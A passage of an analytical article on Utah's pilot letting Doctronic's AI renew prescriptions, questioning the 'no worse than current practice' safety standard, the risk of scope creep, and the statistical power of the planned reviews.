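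The list of covered drugs also has to stay short for the guarantee to hold. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe. His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said the company can tune the system to approve more requests, since doctors found many referrals overly cautious. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but error rates from phase one would no longer describe the tuned system. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, considers most of the covered drugs low risk but warns of this kind of "scope creep" (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

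### What "no worse than current practice" leaves open

The office's comparison with ordinary renewals is a fair argument against banning the pilot. Refusing a renewal can also cause harm, and the office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their drugs as prescribed. If Doctronic were as safe as a covering doctor and much faster, patients would probably benefit.

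But the memorandum compares how much information each service has, not what happens to the patients. Two services with equally limited records can use them very differently. The office acknowledges that Doctronic's patients may differ from other patients because they chose to use an AI.

The comparison with pharmacists is even weaker. A pharmacist's emergency refill in Utah usually covers a month while the patient tries to reach the prescriber, but Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again.

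A safety specification would need a numerical limit, such as no more than 20 seriously harmful renewals per 100,000. "No worse than current practice" provides one only if someone has measured how often conventional renewals cause harm. The office gives no such figure, and it admits that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited.

The planned reviews could not establish a limit that low. If doctors found no seriously harmful renewal among the 1,250 patients in phases one and two, the 95 percent upper confidence limit would be about 240 per 100,000 patients. If 5 percent of those patients took anticoagulants, the limit for that group alone would be nearly 5,000 per 100,000. Both figures assume that the reviewers would recognise every harmful renewal, which they could not do from the interview alone. Someone would have to follow up the patients to find out who was later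 admitted to hospital with a bleed.
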